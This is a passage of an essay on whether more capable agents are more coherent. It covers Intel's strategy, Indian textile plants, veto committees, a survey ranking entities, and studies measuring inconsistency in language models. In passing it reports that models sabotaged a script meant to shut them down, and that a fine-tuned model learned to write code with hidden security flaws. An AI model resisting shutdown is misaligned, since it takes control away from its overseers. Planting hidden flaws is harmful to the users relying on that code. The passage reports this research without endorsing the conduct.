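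The debate ended in 1985. In Grove's account, which SKMurphy quotes, he asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them. Moore answered that he would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Intel earned one cent per share that year and lost $173 million the next, when it laid off workers and closed plants. But it already had another profitable and growing business to rely on.

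Burgelman credits the wafer rule with stopping Intel from committing ever more to its original business. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* points out that he also admits Intel may just have been lucky. At first, the company could convert its factories from DRAMs to other chips fairly easily. If microprocessors had needed entirely different factories, planners couldn't have switched a few wafers at a time, and a senior executive would have had to approve the new buildings.

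Nobody can rerun Intel's history with another rule, but Mollona, in *A System Dynamics approach to the analysis of the intra-organisational ecology theory*, simulated it. His imaginary firm resembles Intel, and its original industry suddenly becomes unprofitable while a new one becomes profitable. He tried three ways of dividing resources:

- By profit, with resources going to the business with the highest margin per wafer. This firm adapted successfully.
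- In proportion to each business's earnings. This firm adapted but did much worse.
- By political power that managers had built up in the past. This firm failed to adapt.

In another simulation, even a firm that divided resources strictly by profit failed if its leaders did too little to support experiments. New products usually lose money at first, so a rule that rewards current profit will underfund them. The wafer rule could move Intel into microprocessors only because people had already developed microprocessors for other reasons. Mollona built his model from Burgelman's account. The simulations therefore show that Burgelman's explanation is consistent, but they aren't independent evidence that it is true.

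Intel's greatest success came later, when it was much more coherent. As chief executive from 1987, Grove concentrated the company on microprocessors for personal computers. Burgelman, in *Strategy Is Destiny*, calls this a rare case of a leader setting a goal and getting a whole company to pursue it. But the focus eventually tied Intel so closely to the PC market that new businesses struggled, as Burgelman (2002) found in *Strategy as Vector and the Inertia of Co-evolutionary Lock-in*. Intel's history is therefore decent evidence that a firm can find a good strategy while contradicting itself, but not that contradictions help once it has found one.

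### What keeps inconsistencies from adding up

The wafer rule is one of several arrangements that let people who disagree do useful work without first settling their disagreement.

A budget is the simplest of these. Departments ask for more money than the firm has, and the budget reduces their requests to a total the firm can pay. Divisions can still disagree about whose project comes first, but they can't all spend the same money. *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (2002), a four-year study of Intel, describes how capital budgeting can also coordinate investments that are worth much more together, such as a new manufacturing process and the chips designed for it. But a balanced budget can still fund two projects that undermine each other. The money may also go to whoever has the most influence, as in Mollona's political firm.

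Dividing a firm into nearly independent units keeps a mistake in one of them from ruining the work of the others. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this in 1962 with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls apart if the phone rings before he has finished. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch, so an interruption costs her at most the block she is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, finishing an assembly of $n$ parts takes an average of

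$$\frac{1-0.99^{n}}{0.01\times 0.99^{n}}$$

steps. For Tempus, $n$ is 1,000 and a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs 111 blocks at about 10.6 steps each, or fewer than 1,200 steps in total.

A change of plan can interrupt a firm's work as the phone interrupts a watchmaker's. If each division has its own products and staff, one can start over while the rest carry on. This works less well when divisions share customers or factories, as with Google's search summaries and its ads on other people's websites. Separation can also protect a division too much. Burgelman notes that firms with several businesses are often pressed to shield some of them from competition those businesses would face on their own.

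Slack is spare money, time or capacity that firms build up in good years. It lets them absorb mistakes and run experiments that a strict profit rule would reject. Slack fails when losses outlast it, and until then it can make them easy to ignore. A firm with a lot of slack can also put too much of it into experiments too early. According to *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, this weakens the business that funds the experiments, which leaves less money for both.

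Accountants turn thousands of receipts into a few numbers that managers can compare with their targets. A gap between the two shows that something is wrong, often before anyone knows what. Auditors then check whether the numbers are true, for example by counting the stock. Accounts cover only what somebody records, so an insurer's accounts don't show how much its underwriters' quotes differ. Sometimes the best signal is an impression rather than a number. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), the earliest hints that Intel should leave the DRAM business came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had treated them with derision.

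Routines preserve a solution after the person who found it has left. A new clerk in the department store that Cyert and March studied could price a coat correctly on the first day, without knowing who had chosen the pricing rule or why. Burgelman describes a theory that firms with reliable routines are more likely to survive, because customers and investors can count on them. But people keep following a routine after the reason for it has disappeared. The theory predicts that the reliable routines that help firms survive will also make it hard for those firms to change.

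Competition removes firms that lose too much money, even if nobody finds out which inconsistency caused the losses. Most small new companies don't survive. But competition acts on whole firms, so a firm with one excellent product can survive and keep a dozen bad habits. Competition also removes badly run firms only if better ones can grow enough to take their customers.

### How much waste survives in Indian textile plants

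Economists have often assumed that competition leaves little room for bad management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested how much difference management makes by running a randomized trial with large textile firms in India, each with about 300 employees. All the plants received a diagnosis of their management problems, and a randomly chosen group then received four months of free help from a major international consulting firm (summarized in a policy brief, Bloom 2011).

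The advice was about ordinary things, such as keeping track of defects and stock. A plant that doesn't know what is in its storeroom may buy yarn that it already has, so that the buyer and the storekeeper work against each other without either noticing. The Innovation Growth Lab lists the average effects on the plants that received help:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Quality defects | down by about a third |
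| Inventory | down by about a sixth |
| Output | up 9.4% |
| Productivity | up 16.6% |
| Yearly profit | up about $325,000 |

The consultants estimated that their help would have cost a firm around $250,000 at normal prices. At that price it would have paid for itself in about nine months. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants.

These estimates are uncertain because the trial included only about 20 firms. A 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues put the productivity gain at about 10%, well below the published figure. But even 10% is a lot to gain from four months of advice.

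Bloom and colleagues think the firms hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Many didn't know the practices existed or didn't realize how much they would help. Competition hadn't forced them to find out, because limits on managers' time made it hard for well-run firms to expand. Bloom and colleagues also mention obstacles to new firms entering the industry.

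A firm can therefore waste a great deal and still survive, so survival is poor evidence that its inconsistencies do little harm. The trial also supports the view that more capable agents will be more coherent, since better coordination made these plants more productive and helped the firms grow. However, the consultants changed many things at once, and some of the gain probably came from better knowledge, such as how to maintain a machine, rather than from getting people to stop undoing each other's work.

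When Bloom and some of his colleagues returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. One of the most common explanations was that a manager had left. The plants that had received help were still better managed than the others, so routines can outlast staff, but apparently only if someone continues to care about them.

### A committee that can't be money-pumped

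The plants passed up large gains, but nobody was exploiting them with a money pump. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a group can be safe from money pumps without having one consistent set of preferences. His example is a committee in which every member can veto a change.

Suppose that Ruth and Sam own a café with a spare room. It could be a storeroom, a kitchen or extra seating, and they value these as follows:

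| Use of the room | Value to Ruth | Value to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Seating | 2 | 1 |

Ruth and Sam change the room only if at least one of them gains and neither loses. If it is a storeroom, they will turn it into seating, which both prefer, but Ruth will veto turning it into a kitchen. If it is already a kitchen, Sam will veto turning it into seating or a storeroom.

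As a pair, Ruth and Sam have no preference between the kitchen and the storeroom, and none between the kitchen and the seating. If these were ties, the storeroom and the seating would be equally good, but both agree that the seating is better. Their joint preferences are therefore incomplete, like those of the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and no single utility function can represent them.

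Still, nobody can money-pump the café. Let $R(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the values of situation $x$ to Ruth and Sam. Any change they accept makes at least one value higher and neither lower, so over a series of accepted changes from $x_0$ to $x_n$,

$$R(x_0)+S(x_0)<R(x_1)+S(x_1)<\dots<R(x_n)+S(x_n)$$

They can never return to where they began, because the total would have to be higher than itself. If they both like money, they also can't end up with the same room and less money.

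What people and firms choose can depend on where they start. People who would never turn a storeroom into a kitchen might keep a kitchen they already had, and a firm can remain in a business that it would never enter today. The management writer Peter Drucker suggested that managers ask of every product whether they would start selling it now, knowing what they know. At Intel, Grove's question to Moore about what a new chief executive would do had much the same effect, since a newcomer would have had no attachment to DRAMs.

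The proof relies on several assumptions that real firms often violate. It assumes that each member has complete and consistent preferences, but the choices people make and the prices they give often contradict this. The members and their preferences must also stay the same. If Ruth sells her share to someone who loves kitchens, the café can pay for seating this year and replace it with a kitchen the next. The status quo must always be available, but leases expire and suppliers close. Every member also needs a veto, which the three divisions whose votes formed a cycle didn't have.

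Vetoes can also block a set of changes that would benefit everyone. Suppose Ruth and Sam own two cafés, one with a storeroom and one with a kitchen. A builder offers to turn the storeroom into a kitchen, and Ruth vetoes it. Another builder offers to turn the kitchen into seating, and Sam vetoes that. If they had accepted both offers, they would have had a kitchen and seating instead of a storeroom and a kitchen. The total value of the two rooms would have risen from 1 to 2 for Ruth and from 2 to 3 for Sam.

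They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that Ruth won't veto the first change if Sam won't veto the second. Wentworth and David Lorell describe such a contract in *Why Not Subagents?*, where two people share a pizza and each waives a veto because both expect to gain overall. This weakens Wentworth's original argument, because once Ruth and Sam have made their deal, they choose as if they maximized the sum of their values, which is an ordinary utility function. A committee whose members can make enough deals like this will become more coherent.

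Such deals require the members to foresee what offers they will get and to trust each other. If the first builder comes in March and the second in June, Sam has his new kitchen by spring and may be tempted to break his promise. Firms can handle this better than most groups, because they can write contracts and compensate whoever loses.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates a weak standard of coherence, never falling for a money pump, from a strong one, taking every certain gain. One speaker thinks that many real groups meet the weak standard but far fewer meet the strong one. The other expects sufficiently competent members not to pass up certain gains. The Indian plants fit the first view, since they survived for years without an easy gain of $325,000 a year. But they missed it mainly out of ignorance, not because of vetoes, and they took much of it once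 someone showed them how, which fits the second view.

### What we can learn from the survivors

Intel and Google are famous because they succeeded. Firms that contradicted themselves and went bankrupt early are much harder to study, and leaving them out can make inconsistency look less harmful than it is.

Imagine 1,000 new firms, 900 with inconsistent strategies and 100 with consistent ones. If 5% of the inconsistent firms and 20% of the consistent ones survive, there will be 45 inconsistent survivors and 20 consistent ones. Someone who studies only the survivors will find that 69% of them are inconsistent, although consistency made survival four times as likely.

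Success may also cause inconsistency. A firm with billions in the bank can afford two conflicting strategies more easily than one with ten employees and little money. Google may be able to afford its contradictions only because it has already succeeded, so they are weak evidence about how it became so capable.

This casts doubt on the prediction that other capable agents will probably be incoherent too, but not on the claim that capability doesn't require full coherence. To assess the prediction, we need to know whether firms succeed despite their inconsistencies, or whether the inconsistencies we notice are mostly about minor matters.

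It seems quite plausible that firms need to be coherent about only a few things. A firm will soon be in serious trouble if it can't pay its staff, doesn't deliver what it sold or breaks the law too openly, but it may do fine with a confused mission statement. Intel was inconsistent about what kind of company it was but fairly strict about how much each wafer earned. If this is typical, capability in general requires coherence about only a few things.

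Two kinds of study could help tell these explanations apart. Researchers could measure how consistent new firms are and then follow all of them, including those that fail. They could also repeat the Indian trial with different treatments, each removing a different kind of inconsistency from randomly chosen firms.

| If this is true | Among new firms | In a randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency is mostly harmless | inconsistent firms fail about as often as others | removing it helps little |
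| Inconsistency is costly, but some firms survive it | inconsistent firms fail more often | removing most kinds helps |
| Only a few things need to be consistent | failures depend mainly on inconsistency about cash, delivery and the law | removing it helps much more there than elsewhere |

Researchers would have to decide which things matter before looking at the results. Otherwise they could look at any successful firm, find something it was consistent about, and declare that this mattered.

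The Indian trial is evidence that inconsistency does harm, at least on the factory floor. The evidence about strategy is much weaker. Most other American makers of DRAMs also left the business in the mid-1980s, so the wafer rule alone can't explain why Intel left. It may explain why Intel had so many other products to sell when it left, but testing that would require comparing how its competitors divided their factory capacity among products in the years before they left.

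## Whether smarter entities are less coherent

Intel and Google show that a firm can contradict itself and still do well, but two firms are too few to show whether agents generally become more or less coherent as they get smarter. We need to compare many agents of different kinds to learn that. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models. He, Hägele and others later looked for the same trend in the mistakes of language models.

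### Sixty entities, ranked twice

One scientist listed well-known machine-learning models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five scientists, including the one who listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All the scientists had a PhD or were working on one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning.

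The first group of raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them that he meant capability and not competence, so they should try to ignore how well an entity used its intelligence. He put the question about coherence in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

- How well can we explain the entity's behavior as an attempt "to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
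- How well does its behavior fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

To limit his influence on the results, he didn't tell the raters what he expected, shuffled the list for each of them, and asked each about only one of the two properties so that nobody would think about how the two were related. He then averaged the ranks for each entity.

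Entities that raters ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence within each of three groups: living creatures (including people), organizations and machine-learning models. The three groups didn't lie on a single line, because raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Comparisons between groups are hard to interpret. For example, at least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual person simply because organizations consist of people.

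The six raters mostly agreed about intelligence but ranked coherence very differently. An average can still be reliable when people disagree at random, and Sohl-Dickstein calculated that the trend was larger than the uncertainty in the averages. But averaging doesn't help if the raters understood the question differently, which he thinks is likely.

### What the raters may have meant

The three versions of the coherence question can have different answers. The cello-playing baker with children might rank low on the first version, because she has no single goal, but high on the third, because she doesn't undermine her own work. The rankings may partly reflect that smarter creatures can pursue more kinds of goals, which wouldn't be evidence that they undermine their own work more.

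The first version also pushes raters towards judging how simple an entity is. As Shah showed with the robot that only twitches, any behavior fits some utility function, so a literal-minded rater would have to tie all 60 entities for first place. To tell them apart, the rater has to consider how simple each entity's utility function is.

An entity with simple behavior can be worse at pursuing goals than one with more complex behavior. A thirsty rat in a box with a lever that releases water may learn to press the lever, but an oak tree never will. The rat is better at getting what it needs in unfamiliar circumstances, which is what matters for predictions about AI. Yet a rater could easily decide that the tree is more coherent, because a few words about light and water cover most of what it does, while a rat also explores, plays, fights and hides.

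Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and we just understand less of what crows do. Crows also have more ways to go wrong, because they can do more. We say that someone who heats her house with the windows open is wasting money, but we don't say this about her thermostat, because it can't close the windows.

The list of organizations has another problem, which is that somebody had to have heard of them. Imagine 400 organizations, of which half are smart and half are coherent, with no relation between the two:

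| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Smart | 100 | 100 |
| Not smart | 100 | 100 |

Suppose there are 400 organizations, with 100 in each combination of smart or not and coherent or not, so that the two traits are unrelated. An organization becomes well known if it is smart or coherent, and otherwise stays obscure. Among the 300 well-known organizations, half of the smart ones are coherent, compared with all of those that aren't smart. Someone who studied only these 300 would conclude that being smart makes an organization less coherent, even if every judgement about them was correct.

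The same thing could have affected the lists of well-known people and well-known AI models. It is a less plausible explanation for the organisms, since an animal doesn't need to achieve anything to be listed. The bigger problem there is probably that jellyfish are simple.

The raters were supposed to ignore how well an entity used its intelligence. But in the argument from people and firms, capability means bringing about outcomes that are hard to achieve, which depends heavily on how an agent uses its intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share it applies coherently. With made-up numbers, an agent that applies 90% of a total capability of 10 has an effective capability of 9, while one that applies only 50% of 100 has 50. So even if smarter agents are less coherent, they may be much better at achieving their goals.

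He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive, because it collected the subjective opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. He also thinks the trend might reverse if entities become smart enough to examine their own behavior and make themselves more coherent. People may already do this when they found organizations with a clear mission. He would take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together in AI.

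A better study, he suggests, would identify the resource that limits an entity, such as food for an animal or staff for a company, and measure how much of it goes to things unrelated to the animal's survival or the company's mission. This would be much harder than asking friends to sort a list. The researcher would have to decide, for instance, whether a young animal wastes energy when it plays, or whether fundraising is part of a charity's mission.

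We can therefore learn quite a lot from the survey about how scientists use the word "coherent", but not much about whether smarter machines will undermine their own efforts.

### Sorting errors into steady and scattered

Measuring a model's behavior avoids the problem of what raters mean by "incoherent". Hägele and colleagues gave language models the same task at least 30 times and calculated their error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance between tries rather than steady bias.

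Suppose two models each try a programming task many times, and ten automatic tests check each program. Each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The strong model passes all ten tests on 90% of its tries and none on the rest. The weak model always fails six of the tests and passes each of the other four half the time.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.10 |
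| Error | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.90 | 0.125 |

The strong model makes one eighth as many errors as the weak one, and its results vary slightly less. But its error-incoherence is seven times as high, because it makes hardly any steady errors.

This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. If a model passes a test with probability $p$, its variance on that test is $p(1-p)$ and its error is $1-p$, so

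$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For several tests, it is the chance that the model would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again. (When the weak model fails a test, there is a ¾ chance that the test was one of the six hopeless ones and a ¼ chance that it was one the model passes half the time, so the score is ¼ × ½ = 0.125.) A high score therefore means that trying again will often help, which is useful to know but isn't what most people mean by incoherence.

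Hägele and colleagues tested models on programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in published software. They also used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, as well as questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model answered each multiple-choice question 30 times, three times after each of ten different sets of sample questions. In a check with 100 tries per question, the overall estimates stabilized after about 30.

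### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer, and they write much more for some questions than for others. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of this reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length in every set of tasks. On the programming tasks, it also rose with the number of actions the model took. In one of their most extreme examples, a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every try.

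Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer about harder questions, but only if their errors on those questions were more scattered as well as more frequent, as they would be if the models were guessing. More wrong answers don't automatically raise error-incoherence, and for a single test they lower it.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. Splitting the programming attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

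The extra reasoning may not have caused the scatter. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument could make a case for any of them. The result would then come from the questions, and any model would show it. The experiment can't rule this out. But even if it is true, we should expect much the same from agents, because a long task also gives an agent many places where a plausible argument could lead it in a different direction.

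A bigger problem is that wavering may cause long reasoning, rather than the other way round. Someone who can't decide between two flats will think about them for longer than someone who has a clear favorite, and she might choose differently if she had to decide again. Likewise, a model may reason for longer on the tries when it is wavering. Hägele and colleagues also varied how much reasoning they allowed, and a larger allowance slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made errors more scattered, a larger allowance should have raised error-incoherence. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of wavering than a cause. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger allowance helps because it gives models more room to notice and correct mistakes.

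Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence as well. An average of $E$ independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but only $1/E$ of the variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}/E}{\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}/E}$$

If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to science questions, and the variance fell as the formula predicts. An insurer could likewise reduce the noise in its quotes by averaging those of several underwriters. But averaging works only when one can make several attempts before committing to any of them, so it can't help once an agent has deleted a customer's files.

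### Larger models

Comparing small and large models on the same questions tests Sohl-Dickstein's suspicion about smarter entities more directly, and the results were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose somewhat with size. Google's Gemma 3 family showed roughly the same pattern. In Meta's Llama 3 family, error-incoherence didn't rise with size even on the hardest MMLU questions.

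(Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the fall on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key is always right. If it is wrong about a question, a good model will reliably give the true answer and appear to have a steady bias. As models improve, such questions make up more of the errors they have left.)

Hägele and colleagues summarize their results by saying that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM considers this a selective reading. He notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. He thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. He also objects to counting the 2023 survey as one of the settings.

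Hägele and colleagues also ran a toy experiment, in which they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking many small steps downhill. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest Qwen3 model in the study has 32 billion. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

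RobertM replies that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal. That seems right, because a network that gets stuck halfway down the bowl doesn't have the halfway point as its goal. The experiment shows that steady errors can disappear faster than scattered ones, but it provides little evidence about models with the wrong goal, because none of these networks had one.

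The strongest criticism of the results on size comes from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure that relies on logarithms. Graham and colleagues worked out that when each try produces a single letter, as in the comparisons of model size, it comes to roughly this:

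$$\text{Error-incoherence}\approx\frac{\text{share of tries that depart from the model's usual answer}}{\text{share of tries that miss the right answer}}$$

If the model's usual answer is right, the two shares are equal and the score is 1, however rarely the model is wrong. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running the original code on invented answers. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, and this lower score means it counted as more coherent than the model that was usually right.

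A model's score can therefore go up while it becomes steadier. Suppose that a small and a large model answer the same ten questions many times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 5 | 1 |
| All other questions | 5, right 60% of the time | 9, right 90% of the time |
| Tries that depart from the usual answer | 20% | 9% |
| Tries that miss the right answer | 70% | 19% |
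| Error-incoherence | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The large model changes its answer less than half as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is higher because its consistent mistakes have mostly disappeared.

Something similar happens when children learn arithmetic. A pupil who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, so that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, makes the same mistake every time. After she learns the right method, she gets most sums right and makes an occasional slip. Nearly all her remaining errors follow no pattern, but nobody would say that learning fractions had made her less coherent.

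To see whether this matters in practice, Graham and colleagues rescored the original data in four other ways. They calculated:

- the entropy of a model's answers, which is higher the more evenly it spreads them over the options
- how often two tries at the same question disagree
- how often a try departs from the model's usual answer
- how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right.

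On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The same was true on GPQA. The larger models were more coherent in the ordinary sense of giving the same answer on repeated tries, even on the questions where Hägele and colleagues had found signs that larger models were less coherent.

This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' results. They still suggest that a better model's remaining errors on hard questions may be less often fixed misconceptions and more often slips, but that is very different from a smart agent becoming a hot mess.

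### What the authors conceded

Much of the argument about the paper was over the word "incoherence". In the first version, Hägele and colleagues used the word without qualification to mean a share of error, and RobertM accused them of switching between this technical meaning and the ordinary one. As he points out, the share doesn't measure how much error there is.

The share also doesn't measure how steadily an agent pursues a goal, because Hägele and colleagues compared the results of separate tries, not the steps within each try. Suppose two agents have to make a website faster. The first picks a different plan on each try and follows it to the end, and some of the plans work. On every try, the second starts to rewrite the database, drops that for a new server, drops that too, and fails in exactly the same way. The second agent would have an error-incoherence of 0, even though it behaves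 more like the company with three chief executives.

One of the paper's authors accepted much of this in a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The group hadn't studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single try fit together. The author also agreed that parts of the text overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI.

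Hägele and colleagues then revised their paper and the blog post about it. They now mostly write "error-incoherence", and in the post they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They also replaced the post's warning that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower claim that larger models won't necessarily make more coherent errors. They call the effect of longer reasoning and action their most robust finding, and they still expect that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

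The narrower claim is still worth testing, because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Developers can reduce scattered errors by running a model several times or having it check its work. Neither will do much about a mistake the model makes every time. Fixing that usually requires changing what the model has learned.

### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, on models that are now well behind the best ones. Nobody seems to have measured error-incoherence in models from 2026. The closest work is the main experiment by Graham and colleagues, who used their own measure to test 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5.

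Graham and colleagues wanted to exclude two reasons for giving different answers that would not be signs of incoherence. One is that a question can have several reasonable readings. In an example they cite, models that had to solve a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would shut them down, but mostly stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The other is indifference, as when someone picks tea or coffee at random. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible agent should have a definite view, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours.

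Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into groups, so that answers went into different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the score is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position has a score of 0 and one effective position. A model that splits its answers evenly between two positions has two, and one that departs from its usual position once in 20 tries has about 1.2.

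The 16 models averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is good evidence that they rarely contradict themselves on simple and important questions, but Graham and colleagues don't claim that the models are coherent in general. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The models also had no tools, and most had their reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from this experiment whether errors still become more scattered as reasoning and action get longer, which was the most robust finding from 2025.

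Some other models did much worse. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on narrow sets of examples, as other researchers had done to study how models go wrong. One version learned to write code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Across all the questions, this version held about 2.4 effective positions.

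That version's score on school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%, so it may have contradicted itself because it had become less capable. But other versions became less coherent without getting any worse at mathematics. Two of these had learned to give politically slanted answers to questions about economics. When Graham and colleagues mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into their training data, both versions returned to the original model's level of coherence. All of these versions were the same size, so the differences between them must have come from what they had learned.

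## Inconsistent choices in language models, measured against people

Graham and colleagues found that recent models rarely contradict themselves when someone asks them the same simple question 20 times. The student in Oregon would have passed a test like that, because he contradicted himself only when Lichtenstein asked about the same bets in a different way. Researchers have now tested language models this way by swapping the order of two options, adding a third or rewording the problem.

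### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investments. One investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven are open-weight models, which anyone can run, so Buchanan and Foster could read the exact probability of each letter. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

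When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favored it every time. The models also had few circular preferences. When they favored A over B and B over C, eleven models also favored A over C in at least 95% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku did in 86%, while guessing would give 50%.

However, Buchanan and Foster showed the models each pair in both orders and averaged the results before looking for circles. Averaging removes any tendency to favor whichever option comes first or second, and this tendency was often strong. They measured it in the open-weight models by counting how often a model picked the same position in both orders, and therefore a different investment each time.

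| Model | One investment clearly better | Higher return, higher risk | About equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 16.1% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| All seven | 0% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The effect of position in the last column is mostly harmless, since it hardly matters which of two equally good investments a model picks. The middle column matters more, because an investor who delegates decisions mainly needs help when return and risk conflict, and in those cases position decided about one choice in seven. Buchanan and Foster's own figures thus contradict their claim that position matters only between identical investments and therefore has no economic consequences.

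They also estimated how much position and return each affect a model's choice. Dividing one estimate by the other shows that, for Qwen 3 14B, coming first was worth about as much as 2.2 extra percentage points of expected return. Asking models to explain their reasoning before they answered made this worse in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tried:

| Model | Value of position, answering at once | Value of position, reasoning first |
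|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 point | 1.9 points, for coming second |

These are small models, and the result may not hold for better ones. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that reasoned for longer followed the axioms of choice theory considerably better.

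Buchanan and Foster's other main test added a third investment that was worse than both of the first two. This shouldn't affect the choice between those two, but it did change the odds of picking one over the other. Gemma 4 31B's average score corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15, for example from 2:1 to 30:1, while Llama 3.1 8B's corresponds to a factor of only 1.2. But the score partly measures how decisive a model is, because a model that chooses almost at random has nearly even odds with or without the third investment. Llama 3.1 8B's response to differences in return was about 40 times weaker than Gemma 4 31B's. A large change in the odds also doesn't necessarily change which investment the model picks.

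Training can remove much of this inconsistency. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk. Their first version learned this attitude accurately but scored only 0.36 out of 1 on the test with the third investment. They then added direct penalties for responding to position or to irrelevant options. The new version scored 0.95, had practically no preference for either position and was no less decisive. So a model can learn a preference without learning to ignore how the options are presented, and developers may have to train for that separately.

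On some tests, even old models look more consistent than people. Dutch adults averaged 0.881 on the CCEI, a consistency score. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997.

### Shopping

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents in a setting closer to ordinary use. An agent visited an online shop, looked at the pages of two similar products, wrote down its reasoning and put one in the cart. The researchers varied the order, ratings and prices, and sometimes added a nudge, such as a line calling a product a best seller. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Thirty people also made 50 of these choices each.

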